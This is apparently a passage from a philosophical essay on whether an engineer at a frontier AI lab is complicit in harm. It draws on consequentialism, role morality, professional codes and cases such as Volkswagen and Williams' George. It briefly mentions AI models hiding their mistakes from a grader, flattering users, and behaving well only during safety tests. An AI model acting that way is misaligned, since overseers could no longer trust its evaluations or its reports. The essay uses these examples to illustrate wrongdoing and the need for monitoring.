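The figures about AI in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose 100 engineers, including the reinforcement learning engineer, together bring forward the release of a powerful model by 30 days. If they all contribute equally, she accounts for 0.3 days. Now suppose 30% of her work adds to what frontier labs do as a whole, after allowing for the people she displaces, some of whom join rival labs. She then brings the release forward by 0.09 days, or about two hours.

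Suppose also that each month of lost preparation adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance that AI causes human extinction. She takes away 0.003 of a month, so she adds 3 in 10 million to that chance. Among 8 billion people, this comes to about 2,400 expected deaths:

0.09 ÷ 30 × 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 2,400

If only 5% of her work is a net addition, she causes 400 expected deaths, and if 90% is, she causes 7,200. Being easy to replace greatly lowers the total, but 400 expected deaths would still be a terrible thing to cause for a salary. Consequentialists who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent would arrive at far larger numbers in every case.

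The same arithmetic is a good answer to the claim that the field is too big for one person to matter. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by only 1 in 6,000. But if the whole field added one percentage point to the risk of extinction, an average researcher's share would be about 13,000 expected deaths. The adviser's better argument is that what people learn from capability work could later make them much more useful to safety.

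The engineer might try to make up for the harm by donating money. In 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, MacAskill and Todd estimate that $50,000 given to a very effective malaria charity saves about seven lives. At that rate, she would have to donate about $17 million to save 2,400 lives.

A benefit included in the calculation could reverse the result much more easily. Suppose her lab is more careful than its rivals, and by helping it stay ahead she lowers the chance of extinction by 4 in 10 million. Her work then lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million overall, saving an expected 800 lives. But if she could have lowered the risk by 2 in 10 million by doing safety work elsewhere, taking the lab job is still a mistake. Nobody can estimate these effects to within a few parts in 10 million, so a slightly different opinion of the lab's managers is enough to change the job from very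 harmful to very good, or the reverse.

On the invented figures, each day of acceleration causes about 27,000 expected deaths. Earlier medical advances could also reverse the result, but only if the model prevented about that many deaths a day, roughly one in six of all deaths in the world. If the risk per month were ten times smaller, preventing one in sixty would be enough.

The calculation also makes it easier to compare the engineer with someone at an indispensable supplier, because it ignores how remote each person is from the harm. If an irreplaceable chip specialist's resignation could delay the next model by a month, her staying accounts for 800,000 expected deaths, more than 300 times as many as the engineer who trains the model. If the aim is to prevent those deaths, it would be odd to try harder to persuade the engineer to leave than to persuade her, though some people will find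 it absurd that she should worry more than the engineer does.

### Harm that comes only at a threshold

Managers choose a model's release date and don't move it up by two hours because one engineer worked faster, so the engineer's work may make no difference at all. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes why this is awkward for consequentialists. They condemn an act only when it makes a difference, but some harms result from what everyone does even though no single act seems to matter. A theory about consequences ought to deal well with such cases.

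The usual reply is that a small chance of a big effect can be as bad as the certainty of a small one. Suppose the lab releases models once every 90 days. An engineer who saves the team 0.09 days will nearly always leave the release date unchanged. But if the team is equally likely to finish at any point in the cycle, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling the lab to meet a date it would otherwise have just missed. The release then comes 90 days sooner, so the expected effect is 90 ÷ 1,000 = 0.09 days, the same as the time she saved.

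Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) rejects this reply, which Peter Singer, Derek Parfit and others have also given. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains part of the objection. Buffers often separate what one person does from the outcome, and someone who knows about them may be confident that she is nowhere near a threshold. If the software will be ready in January but the data centre won't open until March, the engineer knows that saving two hours won't affect the release. Her expected effect on the date is then almost zero, whatever the average effect may be.

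This is a good objection to using averages carelessly, but it doesn't show that consequentialists reach the wrong verdict. Chappell argues in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that acts with no effect are a problem for consequentialism only if its verdict for each individual differs from its verdict for the group. In the data centre example, the two verdicts agree. All 100 engineers could slow down for several weeks without delaying anything, so they have no more reason to slow down together than separately.

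A lab with spare staff is a harder case. Suppose it employs 100 engineers but could meet its release date with 80, and everyone knows this. If 21 left, the release would be late, but each engineer can see that her own departure would change nothing, so they all stay. A consequentialist can sensibly reply that an engineer who can persuade twenty colleagues to leave with her should do so. But if she has no hope of persuading them, a consequentialist can find nothing wrong with her staying, even though the engineers are together doing something they ought not to do.

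Other harms may have no identifiable threshold. Francis (2020), in *Responsibility for Climate Change*, adapts an example from Kagan in which thousands of factories release a pollutant that spreads evenly around the world. Nobody inhales more than one molecule from any one factory, but the total makes people ill. Similarly, a team might make a chatbot more flattering through a thousand adjustments, each too small for any user to notice.

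Kagan thinks each molecule does a minute amount of harm. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replies that a factory has the same effect on each person whether or not other factories pollute, so if one factory would harm nobody on its own, it is hard to see how it harms anyone when there are thousands. This reply seems to overlook that a molecule may do more damage in lungs that already contain many others, and a little more flattery may matter more in a chatbot that already agrees with almost everything. These are empirical questions, and the engineers could try to answer the one about flattery by testing the chatbot's effect on users after every hundred adjustments.

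Francis accepts that an individual's greenhouse gas emissions do some expected harm but adds that this rarely settles what the person should do. Someone who takes an ordinary taxi instead of a greener one gains a pound or a few minutes, which may easily outweigh the tiny harm. Many engineers could likewise argue that the benefits of working on an ordinary chatbot outweigh their share of the harm, since it helps many people and harms few. The risk of extinction is different because even a tiny share of it can outweigh a good salary.

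### Effects that point in opposite directions

80,000 Hours' own verdict on working at a frontier lab is "it's complicated". 

Its article, last substantially revised in August 2024, recommends many safety and security jobs but warns that most other jobs at these companies speed up the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change all of society. That leaves everyone less time to prepare. As a rule of thumb, it advises against taking jobs that have this speed-up as one of their main effects.

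The article then gives reasons why speeding up might sometimes be good. If engineers hold back now while companies keep building data centres, a later breakthrough could use far more computing power at once, making progress faster and more dangerous. An unusually responsible company might also keep more careless rivals from leading the field. Safety work has mixed effects too, since the human feedback researchers use to make models easier to control has also made them much more useful and probably sped up the whole field.

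The article suggests that refining a model after its initial training speeds up progress less than building a larger one does. This offers little reassurance to the reinforcement learning engineer, because labs have since relied much more on reinforcement learning.

With so many effects in opposite directions, she may not know whether she does more good than harm overall. Some critics say this is true of every act, since even saving a drowning child could have terrible consequences centuries later. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, replies that people should go by expected value and can often rely on rules of thumb. It borrows a distinction between visible consequences, which people can know something about, and invisible ones, which they can't. If nobody has any idea what the invisible consequences will be, they give no reason to let the child drown.

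This reply works well for the child but less well for the engineer, who can foresee the effects she is unsure about. Her work might leave less time for safety research, and it might help a careful company stay ahead. She has some evidence about each effect but doesn't know which is larger. A consequentialist can tell her what to do once she has chosen her probabilities, but informed people choose very different ones.

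Todd said much the same in May 2026 on *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He thought much of the disagreement about working at labs came from different views of how likely a catastrophe is. People who think a catastrophe is very likely and alignment research is hopeless tend to want an indefinite pause. Those who think nobody can stop AI but humanity will probably survive it are much keener on joining a lab to improve the odds.

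People are also likely to make these estimates in their own favour. Todd observed that it is "very convenient" to conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He recommended having friends who are willing to object, and writing down in advance what would make you reconsider. In their article on harmful jobs, MacAskill and Todd add that if someone compares many options using rough estimates, she has probably overestimated the benefits of the one that looks best.

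An engineer can bring the same bias to the cooperation framework, but there she at least has to admit that she wrote the grader, or that she knows about the deaths. In the consequentialist calculation, she can change the answer by being slightly more optimistic about her employer, and nobody can prove her wrong.

### Grave wrongs and rules of thumb

A more serious objection is that consequentialists may have to approve of terrible acts, as the case of the concentration camp doctor suggests. Another example is a contract killer who accepts only jobs that someone else would otherwise do, and who secretly gives all his fees to a charity that saves more people than he kills.

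MacAskill classes hit men, camp guards and child traffickers as having reprehensible careers, which he separates from merely controversial ones in oil, arms or finance. Part of his case against reprehensible careers is consequentialist: a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to kill, and if she did, she would find it harder to persuade others to give to charity and might discredit the whole idea. These reasons don't apply to a callous man who keeps his work secret. MacAskill also thinks there are strong reasons against killing that don't depend on its consequences, but a strict consequentialist can't appeal to them.

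The best consequentialist reply distinguishes what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. Results may determine which acts are right, but people who try to calculate them each time will make mistakes, often in their own favour, and may get worse results than people who follow good rules. MacAskill and Todd therefore advise against any job that directly causes significant harm, even if the person thinks she could do more good than harm overall. They think she will probably overlook some harms, such as damage to her reputation and character, and encouragement to others who take the same job with worse motives. They also think there is usually a similar but harmless job that is almost as good.

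MacAskill and Todd don't apply strict consequentialism. They cite a survey in which only 24% of 931 professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, and they think anyone very unsure which moral theory is right should avoid acts that most theories condemn. They make an exception when the benefits are vastly larger than the harms, with a rough threshold of 100 times, though they think 10 times might satisfy someone closer to consequentialism and a stricter person might require more than 1,000. Below the threshold, they ask whether the harm is a means to the benefit, whether the people harmed have consented, and whether anyone is exploited or treated unjustly. If any answer is bad, it is probably best to refuse.

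The reinforcement learning engineer would have trouble passing this test. Almost none of the people she endangers have agreed to the risk, so on the invented figures she would need to save about 240,000 expected lives to make up for 2,400 expected deaths. She would have to lower the chance of extinction by 3 in 100,000, which very few individuals could credibly claim to do. An alignment researcher might not need the exception if her work does more to reduce the danger than to hasten it.

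MacAskill's best example on the other side is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the German army and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran them less efficiently than someone else would have. MacAskill thinks that anyone who objects to harmful jobs because of the harm they do will find it extremely difficult to explain why Schindler acted well. But the cooperation framework can explain it fairly easily, because Schindler didn't want the army to succeed, he supplied goods rather than fighting, and he had an exceptionally good reason. His case shows that working for a terrible organisation can be right, which most people who care about complicity already accept.

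Schindler is also a poor model for most lab engineers. He did less for the army than his replacement would have, and he could count the people he was saving. An engineer who was the best candidate for her job and works as hard as she can will probably do more capability work than her replacement would. If she hopes to do good by changing the lab from inside, she needs evidence that she can.

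## The role-morality view: what the job permits and requires

Many people justify their conduct by saying that they did their job well. A lawyer who wins an acquittal for a man she believes is guilty may have freed a criminal, but few people think she did wrong, because defending him was her job. Defenders of role morality start from judgements like this one.

The role-morality view combines two claims, and someone can accept either without the other. The permissive claim is that a role can permit acts that would otherwise be wrong. An engineer relies on this claim when she says she only builds the model, while managers decide how to use it and governments set the limits. The demanding claim is that a role adds duties. A lifeguard may have to swim out to a drowning man when everyone else on the beach only has to call for help. If engineering adds duties in the same way, an engineer may owe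 the public more than her colleagues in sales do.

### The case for leaving some judgements to others

The lawyer's defence is a good one. A prosecutor has the police and the state behind him, and the defendant may have only his lawyer. If lawyers refused to defend anyone they thought guilty, they would be deciding cases before a jury had heard them. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) calls this kind of arrangement a division of moral labour. Each person considers only some of the reasons for and against an act, because the institution as a whole is meant to take account of the rest. Applbaum criticises the argument, but he finds versions of it behind markets and elections as well as courts.

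Promises work in a similar way, as the legal scholar Wendel explains. They would be worth little if people broke them whenever that did slightly more good, so someone who makes a promise is supposed to set aside reasons that would otherwise count. Similarly, a lawyer should not decide case by case whether to keep a client's secrets, because clients would not confide in lawyers who did that.

Public officials can also appeal to their role. A tax inspector who thinks a tax is too high should still collect it, because otherwise people would owe whatever their inspector thought was fair. A lab needs some of the same discipline. If each engineer put into the model only what she approved of, nobody could plan a release, and outsiders could not tell who had decided what.

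### The executioner of Paris

Charles-Henri Sanson was the executioner of Paris under Louis XVI. He kept the post through the French Revolution and guillotined members of each defeated faction in turn, often people who had recently given him orders. In *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) imagines Sanson defending himself against the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26: Applbaum, “Professional Detachment”* follows the debate step by step.

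Sanson's defence is better than one might expect. Mercier accepts that capital punishment can be just, so somebody has to carry it out. An executioner who acted on his own opinion of each prisoner would replace the rule of law with his own whims. Worse, if he killed only people he had condemned himself, he would be more like an assassin than an official. Sanson denies that he is a mere instrument. He has judged whether the role as a whole is worth filling, and he would resign if the state became too unstable for his work to keep order. But he will not judge each execution separately, even when he thinks the prisoner is innocent.

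Mercier replies that even though the law may require executions, it doesn't require any particular man to become an executioner. He is asking Sanson only to refuse some executions, not to carry out extra ones. That seems right, because a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners does not turn the shots he fires in battle into murders. Sanson's argument is strongest when a fair court has tried the prisoner and weakens as the trials get worse, and Sanson could see for himself how bad the trials were.

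Sanson might say instead that he does not kill people but carries out sentences. Applbaum answers that a new description of an act doesn't make the old one false. Sanson carries out a sentence and also kills a man. The killing still needs a justification, which his role may help to provide.

Applbaum makes the same point with two imaginary countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and poisons the neighbours for personal gain. In Roland, people inflict the same harms, but each acts as the faithful agent of someone else, and they are proud of their integrity. Their victims are no better off than those in Badland. Similarly, an engineer may truthfully describe her work as "optimising for user ratings", but if it makes a chatbot flatter a paranoid man, she still has to justify the effect on him.

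Applbaum also warns that an act may be wrong even when it is right to allow it. A free country lets people publish false opinions, but that freedom doesn't give anyone a good reason to publish something they believe is false. So even if a government is right not to forbid a training run, the engineers who carry it out may be acting wrongly.

### A chain of justification

The legal philosopher David Luban proposed a stricter test in his book *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). The person must show that a duty of her role requires the act, that the role needs that duty, that the institution needs the role, and that the institution does enough moral good. Wasserman's *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* (1990) explains the test with Luban's example of an official who arranges transport for a famine relief charity.

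The official needs trucks from a powerful local boss. She overhears him sending someone to commit a murder that night, and he tells her that she will get no trucks if the intended victim is warned and escapes. On Luban's account, she can justify her silence because she needs it to get the trucks, and getting them is her duty. The charity cannot deliver food without someone doing that job, and the food will save many lives. Anthropologists working in the same village could not justify the same silence to protect their research, because the knowledge they would gain is not worth a man's life.

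A role therefore excuses harm only to the extent that the institution behind it is justified. Luban thinks the legal system justifies lawyers' all-out partisanship for people accused of crimes, and perhaps for other vulnerable clients facing powerful organisations. In ordinary civil disputes, he thinks the best argument for the adversarial system is that nobody has a better one. That is enough reason to keep the system, but it does not excuse much harm.

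Wasserman objects that the chain fails even in one of Luban's favourite cases. A man charged with murder told his lawyers about two other teenagers he had killed. The lawyers photographed the bodies and told nobody, while the families went on hoping that their children were alive. Luban defends the lawyers because criminal defence depends on confidentiality. But it depends on confidentiality as a general practice, and Wasserman thinks one discreet tip to the police would hardly have damaged that practice. The charity official, by contrast, had to stay silent to get the trucks.

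Wendel's argument about promises gives the lawyers a better answer than Luban's chain does. Their client may have told them the truth only because he trusted them to keep it secret, so they had a reason to stay silent even if speaking would not have damaged the practice. An engineer can use this argument to justify keeping the trade secrets her employer has shared with her, but it is harder to use it to justify continuing the work, because an employer can usually plan around an engineer's departure.

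### The engineer's chain, link by link

Suppose a manager tells the reinforcement learning engineer to make the next model better at long tasks in time for a spring release. The first link holds, because she agreed to do the technical work her managers assign. But if she notices that the grader rewards the model for hiding its mistakes, her job doesn't require her to keep quiet, and the lab would probably be furious if she did.

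Next she has to show that her role needs a duty to follow managers' decisions. It does need some such duty for the sake of planning, but managers may not understand what they are deciding about. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, observes that the people who choose to deploy AI systems generally can't assess the models and assumptions inside them, so the people with the information must be honest and forthcoming with it. If managers are to decide, engineers have to tell them what they need to know to decide well, including things that might delay the release. Dent admits that researchers in companies don't always get to speak to customers, but they can at least inform the colleagues who do.

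A frontier lab can't build better models without people like her, which supports the third link, from the role to the institution. That support is weaker if the lab's worthwhile task is to build AI that is both useful and safe, because such a lab needs capability engineers but doesn't need them to work faster than its safety staff can keep up with.

The last link is the moral worth of the lab, which is the point people dispute. If she believes that her lab is reckless, she is in the position of the anthropologists, and the chain gives her no excuse. If she believes that it does enormous good, she has a justification, but it comes almost entirely from that good rather than from her job title. Many people at labs take a middle view, that their lab is at least better than its rivals. This resembles Luban's argument for civil courts and can excuse only minor harms.

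An engineer's role permits her to work on a product she thinks is silly, keep her employer's technical secrets and accept a decision she argued against, as long as little is at stake. But the role can't by itself justify exposing people to serious danger.

### What takes the place of the judge

A lawyer can safely be one-sided because another lawyer argues against her and an independent judge decides. Applbaum insists that anyone who defends a division of moral labour must explain how partisan acts add up to a good result and show that the conditions for this exist. Rival labs compete to win customers and have the best model, but none of them represents the people endangered by their race. A lab's safety team may argue for those people, but usually to executives who want to release the model.

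New laws supply part of what is missing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. These requirements make it easier to find out what a lab is doing, but a lab can publish a safety framework without having to persuade an independent judge before going ahead.

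Outside assessors come closer to an opposing lawyer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. METR had already tested how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, which is the engineer's own line of work. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI fixed this and now monitors all of those runs for its most capable models.

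That is real progress. If a competent assessor is examining a run, she doesn't need to repeat all of the tests herself. But the assessors are there because the labs let them in, and they can't order a lab to stop. They can give expert evidence, but no independent authority rules on it.

If nobody has the job of weighing the danger, dividing the work brings back the problem of many hands. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) finds the same problem in AI targeting, where nobody may be fully responsible for a killing. An engineer can reasonably leave a decision to others only if she has good reason to think they are making it.

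### Duties that engineers take on

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, killing seven astronauts, the chief engineer at the company that made its booster rockets recommended against launching. His boss told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and he changed his mind. The philosopher Michael Davis used the case in his article *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) to ask why the man should have kept thinking as an engineer.

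Davis argues that a code of ethics is an agreement between members of a profession. Most engineers would prefer not to endanger people, but an engineer who refuses dangerous work alone may lose her job to someone who will do it. If engineers generally refuse, employers have to accept it, and each engineer can do decent work with less personal sacrifice. Anyone who calls herself an engineer benefits from this, so fairness requires her to follow the code too, even when her employer would rather she did not.

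The codes put the public first. NSPE, the US National Society of Professional Engineers, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and IEEE, a worldwide body for electrical and computer engineers, uses the same phrase. IEEE members also agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". If an NSPE engineer's judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". NSPE also expects its members to be faithful agents who protect confidential information, but under its statement on disclosure, an employer's restrictions cannot block a warning about a danger to the public.

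The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has the code most relevant to AI. Davis served on the task force that helped revise it, according to ACM (2018). *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* reports that the code asks for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. Developers who cannot reliably predict a system's future risks must keep reassessing those risks or not deploy the system, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). Under the code, computing professionals must also report signs of risks that could cause harm, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

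The ACM revised its code partly because a technology can be used in ways its inventors never expected. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* gives the example of research on turning flat images into 3D models, which the researchers had not meant for surveillance or drones. Under the older code, developers were supposed to make sure that a program did what they had promised. Under the new one, they are also supposed to look for side effects and possible misuse. This duty is probably wider than any in the reinforcement learning engineer's job description.

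None of these codes binds most AI staff in practice. Governments license doctors, and engineers for some kinds of work, but nobody needs a licence to train a model. The ACM's enforcement procedures cover complaints against its own members, so an engineer who never joined can't be disciplined under them. Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the revision, told Xconomy that the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but that "it didn't happen a lot."

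Davis would say the duty comes from fairness, not from the threat of expulsion. That argument is persuasive for someone who trained as an engineer and benefits from the title. It is weaker for a physicist who moved into machine learning and has never heard of the code, since she has hardly benefited from other people's compliance with it. But much of what the codes require does not depend on belonging to a profession. Anyone who knows about a serious danger to other people that few can see ought to tell someone who can act.

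A code is still useful, because an engineer can more easily tell her manager that her profession forbids something than that she personally dislikes it. For four weeks, OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion but had not emailed the Australian agency. During that time, an IEEE member who knew about the intrusion could have pointed to the word "promptly" in the IEEE's code.

The codes are much less helpful about how much danger is too much. If "paramount" meant that no benefit could justify any added risk to the public, engineers could not build cars. The codes mainly make an engineer partly responsible for deciding what level of risk is acceptable, and she has to find some other basis for that decision.

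### James Liang's defence

An engineer who leaves such decisions to her employer may also end up in prison. From about 2006, Volkswagen engineer James Liang helped design a diesel engine for the American market, and he and his colleagues realised that it could not meet US pollution limits. They wrote software to recognise an official emissions test, and Volkswagen gave Liang the task of making it work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The cars ran cleanly during the tests but released over 30 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxide on the road.

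Liang pleaded guilty and helped the prosecutors. At his sentencing in August 2017, his lawyer called him a decent man who had "blindly executed a crime because of a misguided loyalty to his employer", The Wall Street Journal's *VW Engineer Is Sentenced* (2017) reports. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The judge imposed 40 months and a $200,000 fine. *VW engineer jailed for emissions scandal* reports that the judge wanted to send a message to others.

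Courts later punished people above Liang as well. In May 2025 a German court sentenced Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, to four and a half years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). Heinz-Jakob Neusser, a former executive, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months, Fortune (2025) reports. Their guilt did not reduce Liang's, because several people can each be fully to blame for the same fraud. An engineer therefore remains to blame even if she shows that her manager is too.

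A defender of the permissive claim need not defend Liang, because an employee's duty of loyalty does not extend to fraud. His excuse therefore fails at the first link of Luban's chain. NSPE also forbids engineers to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. An AI engineer who trained a model to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them would be doing much the same as Liang. Most capability work is lawful and has honest uses, so Liang's conviction doesn't settle whether that work is right. It does show that an employer's instructions don't excuse someone who understands their purpose.

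### The railway controller who did not ask

Liang knew what his software did, but MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, describes a train scheduler, J, who never found out what his trains carried. Early in his career he was mildly curious, but his superiors told him firmly to attend only to his own job, and he got into the habit of not noticing. He kept the habit when the trains carried munitions and took Jews to extermination camps. He says afterwards, sincerely, that he did not know and that it was not his place to know.

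MacIntyre thinks J is guilty even if all of this is true, because moral agents are responsible for the standards they reason by as well as for what they do. J relied on his role to determine which facts to consider and never asked whether he should, so he was partly responsible for his own ignorance.

Modern institutions encourage a milder version of the same habit, which MacIntyre calls compartmentalization. In the 1970s he took part in a study of American power companies. Executives gave different answers to much the same questions depending on whether they were answering as executives, parents or citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. They could consider whether people should use less electricity when they answered as citizens, but could not take the idea seriously as executives. MacIntyre thinks someone who adopts new standards with each role loses the ability to judge any of them.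 He recommends asking of one's own society "what it needs you and others not to know".

A defender of roles can reply that nobody could work without ignoring some facts, and MacIntyre himself gives an example. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if he is unbearably arrogant and winning will make him worse. The defender can add that J's real mistake was to work for a murderous state. His work could not be justified at the last link of Luban's chain, so there was no need to blame the division of labour.

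But J could not have used the chain, because he would have had to know what the railway was now for, and he had trained himself not to look. The permissive claim is safe only for people who check from time to time whether the institution still deserves their trust. MacIntyre contrasts the examiner with a clerk in a lost property office who knowingly returns a handgun to a dangerously paranoid owner. The examiner ignores the winner's arrogance because it has no bearing on who earned the prize, but a likely shooting does bear on whether the clerk should return the gun, even if the rule is to return property to its owner.

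Sinnicks, in a doctoral thesis on MacIntyre's account of work, argues that MacIntyre exaggerates how far people accept their institutions' idea of success. Critical communities can therefore survive inside corporations better than MacIntyre allows. Public warnings about the AI industry from more than a thousand AI lab employees seem to support this. But MacIntyre's power executives could also think critically in the right setting. They could not bring those thoughts into a policy meeting, where he says a colleague who persisted would have become "background noise". An engineer who talks about catastrophe over lunch but never mentions it when her team is planning the next training run has the same problem.

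## Whether it matters that someone else would do the work

An engineer who objects in the planning meeting and loses the argument may still tell herself that the training run will go ahead without her, because her manager will give the task to another engineer if she refuses it. People often defend morally doubtful jobs this way, and the main views of complicity treat the defence very differently.

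A consequentialist treats "someone else would do the work" as a factual claim, which reduces the harm an engineer must count only to the extent that it is true. Under the cooperation framework, an engineer who is easy to replace needs a less weighty reason for taking part, but her replaceability can't justify sharing the wrongdoer's aim. Role morality gives the defence very little weight. A lawyer, for example, doesn't justify defending a guilty man by saying that another lawyer would have done it. Davis even treats the availability of replacements as a reason for engineers to have a common code.

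### George and the keener chemist

The best-known test case comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, a teaching version of a critique he published in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work, partly because of poor health. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man replies that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

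Utilitarians, who judge results by how well off they leave people, think George should obviously take the job, because his family gains and the weapons arrive later. Williams doubts that this is right, let alone obvious. He thinks their view leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do. He connects that idea with integrity, and suspects that utilitarians can't make sense of integrity as a value.

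George has a better argument than most people who use this excuse, because he can say that someone else would do worse, not just the same. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, made a similar argument in 2016 when he defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by telling members of parliament that other Western countries would happily take over the business with far fewer scruples (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*). An engineer at a lab she considers careful can say much the same about its rivals.

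### Glover's reply on behalf of results

Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist in almost the same position in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay. He recognizes that the excuse would also cover contract killers and police torturers, since somebody else will always be willing to do those jobs. But he doesn't think that asking "What if everyone did that?" refutes it, because a fair version of the question has to describe the scientist's situation in full. What if every qualified biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it? Again, not much would change.

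Glover looks instead for effects that the scientist has left out. If the scientist refuses the job, he could find more useful research to do, which the other candidates might not bother to look for. Refusing on principle also does a little to discredit weapons work and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons work. If he also plans to work as slowly as he can get away with, he will have to deceive his employer every day and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

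Glover admits that these side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing a job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting it. George seems to be such a scientist, and Williams had already doubted that George's choice was public enough to set an example. Side effects matter more for a famous researcher whose refusal would make the news.

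The remaining question is whether George may refuse even if refusing makes things worse. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that an ordinary brave person can at least make sure that lies don't enter the world through him. Glover objects that people who live by this principle avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer the consequences. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her guardian angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

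Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, replies that the charge of self-indulgence is about motive, so it fits only some of the people who refuse. George may refuse because he can't bear to help anyone make poison gas, or because he enjoys being the kind of chemist who refuses. Only the second motive is self-indulgent. A utilitarian can be just as self-indulgent if he lets down someone who depends on him and cares mostly about seeing himself as a servant of the general good.

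Williams is right about this, but his point only defends George's character. Glover says he would admire a man who couldn't bring himself to do something terrible, but would still think the man had made the wrong choice. If George could be certain of saving thousands of lives by working slowly, his refusal would be hard to defend.

George can hardly be certain what the rival would do, though, when he has only the older chemist's word for it. Williams sets such doubts aside by considering only cases where the worse outcome will follow beyond reasonable doubt, and he calls it "a cop-out" to pretend that such cases never arise. That is the right way to test a principle, but an engineer deciding whether to take a job has to consider those doubts.

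### Harms that people do together

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), accepts that replacement sometimes matters. In his example, a flood has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes the weight of four people on a platform to raise the lift. You could be the fourth, but if you instead go and save ten other people on your own, a fifth person will take your place. Parfit thinks you should go. Crediting yourself with a quarter of the hundred lives for staying would be a mistake, because the miners will survive either way.

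Parfit thinks it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. Suppose two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a defence, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference on its own.

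In a similar example from Glover, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit goes home believing that he has harmed no one, though the villagers are as hungry as before. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, explains that Glover holds each bandit responsible for his fraction of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. Glover's answer avoids the mistake that Parfit finds in the case of the miners, because every bean a bandit takes leaves a villager with less to eat.

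If a lab employs a hundred engineers when eighty would be enough, and they knowingly build a dangerous model, the lab could have built it without any one of them. Parfit's argument lets consequentialists say that each engineer may still be acting wrongly as one of the group.

But the argument is less effective against someone who points to a replacement outside the lab. Both gunmen fired, whereas the person who would take the engineer's job hasn't done anything yet. Suppose the lab could replace its whole team with equally good people by Monday. Even if the entire team refused, the lab would still build the model, so it is hard to show that the team together makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been. To condemn the team on those grounds, Parfit would have to count all the willing outsiders as part of the group, including people who have never worked on the lab's models.

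### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz, whose argument Barrera adapted for markets, avoids this difficulty in *Complicity* (2000) by giving up the comparison. In February 1945, more than a thousand British and American bombers attacked Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. The fire would have burned much the same if any one crew had stayed home, so hardly any airman could identify a death that his absence would have prevented. Kutz thinks each airman is still responsible for the destruction of the city because each had a participatory intention, meaning he intended to do his part in something they were all doing together.

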